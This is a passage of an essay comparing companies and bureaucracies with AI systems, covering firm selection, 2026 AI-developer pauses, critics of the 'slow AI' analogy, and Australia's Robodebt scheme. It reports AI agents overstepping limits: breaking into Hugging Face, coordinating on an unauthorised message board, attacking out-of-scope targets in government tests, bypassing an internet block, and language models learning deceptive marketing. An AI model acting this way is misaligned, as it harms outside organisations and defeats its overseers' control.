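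This objection is strong against the idea that companies have evolved elaborate defences against control without anyone designing them, but weaker against the worry that they lose their restraints. One reader of Yudkowsky's post imagined a population of tiny self-copying machines, each with a circuit that eventually stops it from copying. If one machine's descendants lack a working circuit, a single step of selection is enough for them to overrun the rest. A company may likewise become dangerous without any complex adaptation, by dropping one safeguard such as an auditor who can halt a sale.

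Practices can also spread without companies reproducing. In Alchian's account, imitation plays the role that heredity plays in biology. Firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and their copying errors sometimes turn out to be improvements. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, explain that habits can't be copied directly. A new employee sees how her colleague deals with complaints, does the same, and with enough repetition forms a similar habit. The copy is imperfect, and she may also pick up things her colleague did only that week. Hodgson and Knudsen treat the firm as the vehicle for such habits and routines, which prosper or disappear with it.

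If a tenth of the ruthless firms' business loses the trait, but a tenth of the other firms' business adopts it by imitation, the ruthless firms' share rises from 50 to 53.6 per cent instead of falling.

The evidence on how readily firms copy one another is mixed. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control, although its advocates had promoted it since the 1930s. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in India that supports him. Randomly chosen textile plants received free advice on standard practices such as keeping track of stock and recording defects, and their productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year. The plants could have adopted these practices long before, but competition had not made them do so.

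Takeovers can spread a practice faster than imitation can. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) studied American nursing homes bought by private-equity firms, which buy businesses to sell them at a profit. Short-stay patients became about 11 per cent more likely to die, and the homes cut nursing staff. The staffing cuts spread because the firms had money to buy more homes, not because families sought out homes with fewer nurses.

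Copying is easier still for software. In an October 2025 paper, Batu El and James Zou had language models compete for simulated audiences and trained them on the messages that won (Language Log's *Moloch's bargain* reprints the abstract). When the models competed for sales, sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14 per cent, although the models had been told to be truthful. Training passed on the traits of the winning messages with very little loss between rounds. But the audiences were simulated, and real customers may remember who deceived them.

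### Competition between groups

Selection can also favour people who cooperate. *From Firms to Computation* uses a version of Price's equation that sums selection at several levels, such as employees within firms and firms within an industry. If traits are copied without loss, the change in a trait is the covariance between groups plus the average covariance within them, divided by average growth. Competition inside a firm may reward selfish employees while competition between firms rewards the firm whose employees cooperate.

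For example, two firms might each have 100 salespeople. In both, cheats do better than honest colleagues and recruit more people like themselves. But customers prefer the firm where most of the staff are honest, so it grows while the other shrinks.

| | Honest, before | Cheats, before | Honest, after | Cheats, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly honest firm | 80 | 20 | 96 | 26 |
| Mostly cheating firm | 20 | 80 | 16 | 72 |
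| Both firms | 100 | 100 | 112 | 98 |

The share of honest staff falls within each firm, from 80 to 78.7 per cent in one and from 20 to 18.2 per cent in the other, but rises from 50 to 53.3 per cent across the two combined. In the equation, selection between the firms contributes +0.051 and selection within them contributes −0.016. Dividing the sum by average growth of 1.05 gives the overall rise of 3.3 percentage points.

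*From Firms to Computation* argues that rules can shift this balance. If a firm punishes cheating, lightly at first and then more severely, cheats have less of an advantage within it, and competition between firms can do more to favour honesty.

This is encouraging for people inside the firm, but it doesn't necessarily help anyone else. Members of a price-fixing cartel and soldiers in an invading army also cooperate well. If the salespeople had been honest only with one another, the more cooperative firm might have been better at misleading its customers and keeping regulators out. Selection between groups protects outsiders only when the groups need outsiders' goodwill in order to grow.

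### AI developers in 2026

The companies that train the most capable AI models are a current test case. They are few and seldom close, so selection in Alchian's sense has hardly begun among them. Competition affects them mainly through what their managers expect rivals to do.

In February 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what Alexander would have predicted, because the restraint now lapses when it would make the company lose its position. A serious argument for the change is that if careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones gain share, as the ruthless firms did in the example.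 But every developer that thinks it is more careful than the rest can use the same argument.

In July employees took up the question in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The same month, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), in August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning and held back its largest planned training run until the 28th. Anthropic's models had also broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic halted outside evaluations of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

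In September OpenAI went further and stopped training its latest models after more incidents. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had also dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

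These pauses count against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. They are weaker evidence that a developer will sacrifice its own interests for other people's safety, because they all followed failures and customers also don't want a model that exceeds its instructions. A harder case would be a model that served its customers perfectly and endangered only bystanders, like a car that passes its emissions test but still pollutes the air.

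It is also too early to know how much the September pause will harm OpenAI. Google did not wait, and within days 9to5Google reported the launch of a rival model in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). But on 29 September Reuters reported, in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation far above March's $852 billion. OpenAI may not get that valuation, but it evidently did not expect the pause to frighten investors away. If selection is at work, OpenAI should lose customers and staff over the following year to developers that kept going.

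Restraint can also spread by imitation. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. According to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive promised to match it. Neither company made a comparable promise about pace. A company can admit evaluators on its own without falling far behind, but coordinating the industry's pace requires other companies to take part.

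Three days before Amodei's essay appeared, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) that OpenAI had already asked for a law. The Staffordshire potters had also asked for a law, and got one that bound every firm in their trade. Established companies sometimes welcome rules because smaller rivals will struggle to comply, so asking for a law does not prove good faith. By the end of September, the AI developers had an accord with the White House instead of a law. Six companies signed it, and no court can enforce it.

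## Are corporations and bureaucracies a slow kind of AI?

At the end of 2017, three writers argued that profit-seeking companies were already the runaway machines people feared would come from AI research. Others have made the same comparison and concluded that people should practise controlling companies before they try to control AI, or that AI is less novel than it looks. These conclusions don't all follow from the comparison. An AI system may act faster than a company, or have nobody inside it who can refuse an order, and such differences could matter more than the similarities.

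### The company as the feared machine

Elon Musk illustrated the danger of AI with a machine built to pick strawberries. It keeps redesigning itself to pick more, until it covers the whole Earth in strawberry fields and humanity dies out as a side effect. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang discussed the example in a BuzzFeed essay, which New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses of future* (2022) excerpts at length. Chiang found it odd that a machine could solve problems beyond any human yet never consider whether its plan was a good idea. Then he realised that companies behave the same way. Their managers are presumably able to consider this, but capitalism doesn't reward them for it, and they learn to let the market decide what "good" means.

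Chiang concluded that technologists imagined a ruthless AI because they ran their own firms ruthlessly. He was more worried about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. In a passage that the blogger Boucher quotes, he wrote that the machines, meaning the companies, needed to "wake up".

Jeremy Lent, writing in Common Dreams, blamed the company's legal form. By his account, the first charters limited what investors could lose, to encourage them to fund risky voyages to Asia. Investors who kept the gains but bore only part of the losses became reckless, and after a crash England temporarily banned such companies in 1720. American legislatures at first granted narrow charters, but later granted perpetual ones that let a company do anything legal.

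Lent traced the trouble to the corporate charter, so he proposed one that would commit a company to social and environmental results as well as profit. Shareholders could sue if the company missed its own standards. More than 2,000 companies already held a voluntary certificate of this kind. His remedy is more specific than Chiang's, but the two measures it adds to profit are proxies too. The bicycle mechanic's experience suggests that managers would work on whatever the social and environmental scores measured and neglect the rest.

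The novelist Charles Stross gave the comparison its best-known name when he called companies "very old, very slow" AIs in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a congress of hackers in Leipzig. Each company has an overt goal, such as making cars or beer, and an implicit goal of bringing in revenue, without which it goes bust or a larger company takes it over. It usually earns revenue by pursuing the overt goal, but sometimes its managers change the world around it to bring the money in. Car makers, for example, pay lobbyists to win laws and town plans that suit cars and put buses and trams at a disadvantage. Stross grouped car makers with the oil, road-building and insurance businesses and described the whole as a system that kills about 1.25 million people a year in accidents.

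Boing Boing (2017) grouped Stross with Chiang, but Stross used companies to forecast that the law would lag further behind software than it had behind companies. Cars have seat belts and crumple zones because governments required them, so regulators can restrain a slow AI. But regulators often come from the industry they regulate, and they act late. The European Union's rule on cookie notices took effect in 2011, when websites already had other ways of tracking visitors. Europe's highest court ruled that Uber was a taxi service eight years after the company began.

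He saw little sign that self-directed AI would arrive soon, and he dismissed the singularity, the supposed moment when self-improving AI transforms human life, as a religion in disguise. He also noted that real companies have several aims at once, including whatever the person in charge wants.

One of Stross's own figures weakens the idea that corporations are unstoppable machines. A typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lasted 60 years in the 1950s and now lasts less than 20. He attributed this largely to takeovers, which means that much of the activity continues under another name, but also that one company can evidently stop another even where the public cannot.

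### Artificial agents older than computers

The computer scientist Danny Hillis thinks that superhuman intelligences with their own aims already exist. In *Emergences* (2019), he argues that companies and nation states have developed goals that don't match those of their founders, owners, employees or customers, and that none of these people controls them. His reason is Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics named after the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby. In Hillis's version, a controller needs at least as many possible states as the thing it controls.

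Suppose, for example, that a factory can go wrong in 12 ways, that its manager has three possible responses, and that each response gives a different result for each fault. At most three faults can then lead to any one result, one for each response. So however she matches responses to faults, the 12 faults will lead to at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 different results. She would need 12 responses to get the same result every time.

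Hillis infers that no individual can control something as complicated as Google. That is true if control means deciding everything the company does, but few people want that. Someone who wants Google to pay its taxes will accept any of the countless states in which it does, so they need far fewer responses. A tax authority also has thousands of staff, so it has a good deal of variety itself.

He concludes that people should stop designing rules for hypothetical machines and work out how to build such rules into companies, which "ought to be an easier job". In some ways it is harder, because researchers can test a copy of an AI model in a thousand invented emergencies and then adjust its parameters, but nobody can copy a ministry to see how it would behave in a war. The people who run a powerful institution may also fight anyone who tries to change it.

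When Hillis presented these ideas, the psychologist Alison Gopnik objected that people had on average become healthier and safer since large companies and modern states appeared. She saw no reason in principle why the aims of companies had to conflict with those of individuals. Hillis replied that it depended on the balance of power, and that information technology was shifting it towards very large companies.

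In *The Handover*, Runciman (2023) argues that modern states and companies were the first artificial agents to remake human life, a transformation he calls the First Singularity. They helped to more than double life expectancy, but they could also end the world through war or by exhausting it. Unlike ancient Rome, a modern state can be reproduced elsewhere. Denmark and South Korea have little else in common, but much the same kind of state has made both prosperous. Yudkowsky objects that companies copy themselves badly, but this doesn't refute Runciman's point, because a legal form is easier to copy than a company's character.

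Runciman says these agents have superagency rather than superintelligence. The state in Hobbes's *Leviathan* is no cleverer than the people in it, and Hobbes designed it so that even a foolish king could run it. Its advantage is what it can do, such as raise an army or a tax. AI systems, by contrast, may think well but own nothing and command nobody unless a state or a company lends them its power. He therefore expects the future to depend on how the old artificial agents deal with the new ones. An invitation to one of his lectures, TUM's *Digital Democracies Lecture Series hosts David Runciman* (2024), adds that societies have to adapt the checks they placed on governments and companies to work for AI.

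### Ways of handling information

Danzig groups machines with bureaucracies and markets because all three reduce reality to narrow inputs and find patterns in them, not because of any aims they might have. Some complaints about AI therefore apply to the older systems too. Stock markets are unpredictable, as critics say trained models are, and Danzig points out that we would not need a stock market if we could predict what it would do. People also found bureaucracies and markets artificial and alienating when they were new, but got used to them.

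Bureaucracies usually get their data by demanding it, as when a tax office requires a return. Markets usually offer something in exchange, as when a supermarket gives a discount to customers who let it record their shopping. Machines usually rely on data collected from existing sources, as when an AI developer gathers text from the internet. Danzig concludes that societies should treat machine intelligence as a new addition to the systems they already rely on and regulate.

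His class helps explain shared faults. A form has no box for circumstances its designer did not foresee, and a model may similarly go wrong on a case unlike anything in its training. But the class is so broad that it also includes systems that have never got out of control, such as a weather station and the forecaster who looks for patterns in its few measurements. To know whether a system is dangerous, we also need to know what it can do with its conclusions.

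The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi see large AI models as another social technology, a systematic way of arranging relations between people. Someone who asks a chatbot how to end a lease is drawing on thousands of strangers who wrote about leases, much as a shopper in a market depends on growers she will never meet. Social technologies have to simplify, and Farrell and Shalizi ask who gains from what is left out. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect each load. Owners of grain elevators then mixed good grain with worse until the mixture barely met the higher grade. The farmers who had sold them the grain felt cheated, but found it hard to campaign against something that looked like a technicality.

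Farrell and Shalizi think it is a category error to see large models as developing into agents. Markets and bureaucracies have no intentions, although people have always talked as if they did, and Farrell and Shalizi believe the same is true of models. The economist Brad DeLong mostly agrees. In *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, he applies the term "slow AI" even to democracies and professions. But he adds that the new systems are fast and adaptive and may become autonomous, and their potential autonomy is the point in dispute.

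The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a difficult case for the view that models are only social technologies. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, which a social technology such as a grade of wheat cannot do. Farrell and Shalizi could answer that OpenAI's engineers had built, trained and launched the agents. That is true and matters for blame, but Hugging Face would have needed protection from the agents whether or not they had intentions.

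### Aircraft and the game of Go

*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, makes the most detailed case against the comparison. It compares companies with a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than people at almost everything, whose only aim is to make paperclips. No such system existed in late 2026, so establishing which of its features real AI systems have requires separate evidence.

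Companies are superhuman at work that people can divide up. Boeing's best airliner is far better than any that a single Boeing engineer could design, because different teams can work on the wings, the engines and the wiring at the same time. Playing the board game Go is harder to divide up. Arbital argues that a company the size of Microsoft would have lost to the world Go champion in 2010, because it could have found its strongest player but would not have played much above her level. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against "the World", a crowd who voted on each move over the internet.

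In 2016, six years after Arbital's imaginary match, Google beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, but it did so by building a machine, AlphaGo. Danzig notes that one of AlphaGo's moves became famous because no human could have foreseen or explained it. A later version became stronger still within days by playing against itself.

By 2026 AI systems had the same kind of strength in mathematics. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and then solved the only one that no AI had solved before. A large staff of ordinary mathematicians would not have helped much with such problems. AI could therefore be more dangerous than a company, because it might find a plan that no committee would think of. The score doesn't show that AI is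 equally good at strategy, though, because nobody can check a plan for defeating a rival the way they can check a mathematical answer.

### Speed and copying

Hiring more people lets a company do more work at once, but it does not make any of them think faster. Nine clerks can process nine forms in the time one clerk takes to process one, but a form that all nine must handle in turn still takes the sum of their times. A company therefore moves at the speed of its staff, and the inspectors and journalists who watch it work at the same speed. An AI system can take many steps before anyone has read about the first. This makes it more dangerous because, as Wiener saw, people avoid the harm from bad instructions mainly by noticing the problem in time to stop.

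AI of late 2026 has the advantage of speed. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to July 11–13. OpenAI found on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. Speed was only part of the trouble, since closer monitoring might have caught them. But anyone hoping to interrupt the attack had three days, whereas the dismissals at Wells Fargo mounted up for about five years, during which anyone who added them together could have raised the alarm.

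Software is also easier to copy than staff. A company that needs a hundred more good engineers has to find and train them, and each will have her own opinions. A developer can run another hundred copies of a model as soon as it has the computers. Arbital expects the copies of a superintelligence to cooperate perfectly. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), a study of the July attack by the research organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI supposed were isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. So large numbers of agents can already organise themselves without permission, though their cooperation was far from perfect, since about 500 took no part.

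Copying can also make AI easier to control. A developer who finds a dangerous tendency in one copy of a model knows to look for it in the others, since they probably share it, and can replace them all with a corrected version. Wells Fargo, by contrast, had to retrain or replace its managers one at a time.

### Improving the machine

Companies take little interest in improving how they think. Arbital gives the example of internal prediction markets, where employees bet on questions such as whether a project will finish on time. Hardly any company has one, perhaps because the forecasts tend to embarrass overconfident managers. A company's thinking depends on human brains, which it cannot redesign, and attempts to improve its decisions often just add procedures. But an AI that could rewrite its own algorithms might use each improvement to find the next. If this happened quickly, a developer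 two months ahead of its rivals could become impossible to catch.

Chiang doubts that a computer could make itself ever smarter. He told Perrigo in a Time magazine interview that this was a good idea for a story, but that it was jarring to hear people treat it as a forecast. He had given his reasons in a New Yorker essay, which University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* summarises. One of his examples was the compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into instructions for a computer. A programmer can get a faster compiler by running a good one on its own code, but repeating the process brings no further gain.

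In 2026 AI did much of the work of building its successors, but people remained in charge. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) states that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) reports that Claude was by then also leading about a quarter of the research and development. Anthropic made that rating with its own models, so an outside check is better evidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

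Chiang's compiler stops improving after one round because it makes programs faster but doesn't find better ways to make them faster. The rejected results leave in doubt whether AI systems can find better methods of improvement without people. This difference between companies and AI could add more to the danger than any other, and it is the one informed people disagree about most.

### Plans, and what they need

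A company is often a worse strategist than its cleverest employee, and sometimes worse than its chief executive. Arbital argues that this is because nobody knows how to combine many people's strategic judgement into something better than the best of them. When a company announces a stupid decision, investors frequently spot the mistake before the company does, and the share price falls. This weakness, which a superintelligence would not have, makes companies less dangerous because a regulator or a campaign group can out-think them.

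AI systems of late 2026 still needed human help, at least in long projects. METR rates a model by how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what METR's tests can measure. Boeing, by comparison, plans an aircraft over many years. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks they completed successfully. In this respect existing AI was less dangerous than a large company, though the task length in METR's earlier measurements had been doubling within months.

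A good planner with almost any goal would want to survive and to gain money, information and freedom of action. Companies pursue these "instrumental strategies" unevenly. Some executives fight for the firm's survival, others are lazy about competition, and almost no employee would do whatever it took to save the firm. In the discussion after Hillis's talk, the political scientist Robert Axelrod suggested that a company's size makes a difference. A single restaurant tries to make money and stay open, but the owners of a huge chain may also try to influence how governments regulate restaurants.

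AI systems have begun to take some of these steps. Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network after OpenAI had switched off its safeguards against hacking. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in 29.2 per cent of runs the model, without being asked, attacked targets outside its task by tampering with software they relied on. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3 per cent of runs. METR thought the agents in the real attack in July had mainly been trying to learn how the test would score them.

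In September another OpenAI agent got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and put questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The agent had a goal by the test that separates an organisation's goals from its side effects, because it found a way round a block. In each of these incidents the model was after access or information, and none shows a model trying to preserve itself. But a model that treats security as an obstacle can do so in every copy, whereas sales staff at Wells Fargo had to deceive customers one by one. This makes AI more dangerous than organisations, and comparing the two OpenAI models gives no reason to think that greater ability will remove the danger.

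### People inside, rivals outside

Tobacco companies found plenty of people willing to sell cigarettes, but Arbital points out that their employees would probably object to being turned into paperclips. The law can also punish employees individually. An executive who had a competitor's boss murdered would risk prison, while most of the gain would go to the shareholders. A company made of people is therefore unlikely to do anything that would ruin all of them.

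This protection is weaker against lesser harms. The staff at Schiphol shredded the squirrels, and thousands of bank employees opened false accounts. Hillis thinks the protection is also shrinking, because software now enforces policies that employees used to ignore when the policies seemed senseless or unkind. A clerk who wants to help a customer may be unable to override the software.

AI models can refuse too. The public version of GPT-6 Astra turns down advanced hacking requests, according to the Free Press Journal in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, claims lead over Claude Fable 5.1 in coding...* (2026). But its developer decides what it refuses and can switch off some of the safeguards, as OpenAI did for the British test. A chief executive can't switch off employees' consciences. A developer could in principle make a model more scrupulous than any employee, so this control could make AI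 either safer or more dangerous than human staff. For now it makes AI more dangerous, because if the safeguards fail there may be nobody else to object.

Companies also have to deal with other companies, governments and customers who are as intelligent as they are and work at the same speed. A superintelligence far ahead of everyone else could ignore them. The AI systems of late 2026 could not, because several developers had models of similar ability, so in this respect AI was no more dangerous than a company. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 points in *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026). Three weeks later a newer Anthropic model led with 58.

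But rivals protect the public only if they oppose one another. Companies sometimes collude to fix prices, and many of OpenAI's agents cooperated in July. Runciman raises the possibility that states, companies and AI systems will work more easily with one another than with people.

### Two conclusions that do not follow

Centuries of living with companies do not show that people can live with AI. Arbital classes this inference as a "harmless supernova" fallacy, the mistake of treating a danger as harmless because it has a precedent, as if living safely with candles were a reason to feel safe near an exploding star. People survive companies partly because companies are slow, plan badly and depend on employees who want to stay alive. AI is already fast, and its developers are working hard to make it plan better.

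People have not always lived comfortably with companies either, so the comparison offers little reassurance about AI. The East India Company, which came up in the discussion with Hillis, began as a trading business and later conquered much of India with its own army. Parliament started to regulate it in earnest in 1773, and the British government took over its territories in 1858, after a major rebellion.

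Others argue that because companies are the real danger, worrying about AI is a distraction. Scott Alexander, who also wrote the essay on Moloch, disputed this in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a reply to Chiang. He agreed that companies and future AI systems might both pursue a goal while ignoring most of what people value, but he thought this resemblance was a strange reason to doubt that such AI could exist. Fusion power stations would resemble stars, and nobody concludes from this that engineers will never build one.

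Alexander, a psychiatrist, also disputed the suggestion that technologists were projecting their own faults onto machines. An amateur therapist might hear a woman say she fears her husband hates their children, decide that she secretly hates them herself, and then discover that the husband is abusing them. A fear can be correct whatever the motives of the person who has it. Alexander also traced the fear of AI to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Yudkowsky, rather than to Silicon Valley billionaires, and said the technology industry became interested later.

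Several of his readers thought he had missed Chiang's point, which was to criticise capitalism using AI as an illustration. They were partly right, but Chiang also wrote that fears of AI did not reflect a real threat, and his comparison doesn't support that claim. One reader made a better case for connecting the two subjects, arguing that the organisations most likely to build a very powerful AI are companies that put money first, so a fault in how companies behave is part of the danger from AI. On this view, a law that made AI developers liable for harm to outsiders would address both worries.

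Legislators have limited time, so it is reasonable to ask which danger deserves more of it. The answer depends on how much harm each might do and how much of that harm a law could prevent. Pointing out that the dangers are alike doesn't help estimate either.

### A central bank that keeps to its mandate

Some people who work on AI alignment use institutions to make a more hopeful argument. In 1977 Congress told the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. The bank is extremely powerful, since its decisions affect the cost of nearly every loan in the country, and by and large it lawfully does what Congress told it to do. If an AI could do the same job just as obediently, people would say the alignment problem had been solved. It is therefore fairer to compare the bank with an AI that has a central bank's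 powers than with a chatbot that has no power to misuse.

The Federal Reserve has made serious mistakes. In the spring of 1980 prices were rising at more than 14 per cent a year. The bank's chairman, Paul Volcker, brought the rate below 4 per cent by the end of 1982, but unemployment rose to 10.8 per cent. In 2021 the bank's officials expected a new rise in prices to pass quickly, but inflation exceeded 9 per cent the following summer. These were errors of judgement, or painful choices between the two goals in the bank's mandate, stable prices and maximum employment, and nobody had to prevent the bank from pursuing some other aim.

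Part of the explanation would carry over to AI. Other government agencies calculate inflation and unemployment, so the bank cannot improve its results by adjusting the figures, as some English ambulance services did. Its powers are also narrow. It can change interest rates and buy bonds, but it has no army and cannot levy taxes. The rest depends on the bank's governors being people, who have reputations to lose, have to answer questions in Congress and live in the economy they manage. An AI with the same mandate would not have these reasons to respect it.

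The example is also favourable. In the 2000s Zimbabwe's central bank created money to fund government spending, and by July 2008 official annual inflation had passed 200 million per cent. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the bank was directly aligned with the government and badly misaligned with the public. An AI as obedient as a central bank would be safe only if the people giving it orders could be trusted or replaced.

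## What changes when an institution's workers and rules are software?

Government offices have been handing small decisions to computers since the 1960s, when they began turning their rules into code, though no central bank has handed its mandate to an AI. By 2026 researchers were also testing teams of AI agents (programs built on language models that can act as well as write) in staff roles. Either change can remove the person who used to handle a case and might have noticed something wrong with it, but it can also remove that person's prejudices.

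### From the clerk to the programmer

For much of the twentieth century, an official judged whether a Dutch student was gifted enough and poor enough to get a grant, and sometimes had to guess what her parents earned from a small shop. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department saw one student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

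In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) use this office to explain how computers changed officials' discretion, their freedom to judge a case for themselves. The grants office began as a street-level bureaucracy, in which the officials who dealt with the public effectively made the policy. It had computers from the mid-1960s, but at first they only stored students' details and printed the officials' decisions. As computers took over more of the work, the office became a screen-level bureaucracy, in which officials typed answers into fixed forms and software worked out most of the result. In the last stage, a system-level bureaucracy, nobody handles an ordinary case, and the people who design the software have the discretion.

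Among other things, the grants office had to decide whether a student's parents were unwilling to pay their share of her costs. An official could listen to her story and decide. A programmer has to define "unwilling" in advance, perhaps as two years without contact. That definition then applies to every student in the country, and the legislators who passed the law may never learn that a programmer chose it.

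This is partly an improvement. Software with no field for sewing can't reduce a girl's grant on that basis, and Bovens and Zouridis thought computers had almost perfected the application of the law. But a designer's mistake harms everyone whose circumstances it fits, not just the people who come to one unfair official's desk.

*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that by the 2010s computers decided about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns that Dutch citizens submitted each year. If the computers got one return in 10,000 wrong, 990 people a year would be affected. Other agencies also use the tax office's figure as a citizen's official income when they decide who qualifies for means-tested help. One wrong figure could therefore make somebody lose several benefits, even though each agency believed it had applied its own rules correctly.

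Some researchers doubt that discretion has moved to the designers of these systems. Zouridis and his colleagues cite one study of Dutch inspectors who kept some of their freedom by using the new systems strategically, and another that found officials still interpreted cases but the computer hid it. For example, an official who thinks a family deserves help can choose what to type. If this is common, a supervisor who reads the records will think the decisions were more automatic than they were. The claim about designers holds best for what Zouridis and his colleagues call decision factories, such as tax and benefit offices. They don't extend it to schools or social work.

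### Robodebt

Australia pays income support by the fortnight so that people get help in the fortnights when they earn little or nothing. Recipients report their earnings as they go. For years the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared these reports with the tax office's record of what employers had paid. It picked about 20,000 files a year in which the gap was largest and an overpayment most likely. An officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if the gap remained, required the employer to supply details.

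In 2015 the government adopted a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that reversed this. The department would treat the tax office's figure as correct unless the recipient could disprove it, and would do nearly everything online. It planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three past years. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, investigated the scheme and reported in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

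The scheme's main fault was income averaging. A woman might earn $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, lose her job, and claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the tax year. While on benefits, she truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. Her employer has told the tax office that it paid her $26,000 that year, without giving the dates. Averaging spreads the $26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, assigning her $1,000 in each, including the 13 in which she had no work.

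Suppose the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and recipients lose 50 cents of it for each dollar they earn above $300. (These rates are invented to keep the sums simple.) Someone earning $1,000 a fortnight would lose $350. The software therefore calculates that the woman was overpaid $350 in each of 13 fortnights, a total of $4,550. A 10 per cent penalty brings her bill to $5,005, although she owes nothing.

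Averaging income is safe only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the Commission, notes that it suited students especially badly because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Yet by late January 2017 the department had raised debts from averaged earnings against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the new online system.

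Recipients could in principle correct the figures, but the design made this hard. The department asked about earnings from as long as five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. It sent letters to old addresses. In the pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact, and the system averaged the income of the rest. Some who did log on confirmed the employer's total because it was right for the year, without being warned that the department would then average it. Staff had also left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to make people reply online.

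Averaging was unlawful as well as inaccurate, since the Social Security Act based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, raised this concern in late 2014. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation, and Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, agreed that the two departments should work on it. By 3 March the proposal on its way to cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary. It didn't mention averaging and falsely claimed that the department would assess income as before.

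In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 notices a week. By January the press had reported many false debts and a young man's suicide. Catherine Holmes, who led the Commission, thought the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme at that point. Ministers instead attacked the critics and insisted that nothing had changed.

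Several bodies could have stopped it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, asked about the law, but departments gave him misleading answers and he reported that the system raised accurate debts. Members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averages alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging for everyone else, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish the rulings. In 2018 outside solicitors drafted advice that averaging was not permissible, but officials never had the advice finalized.

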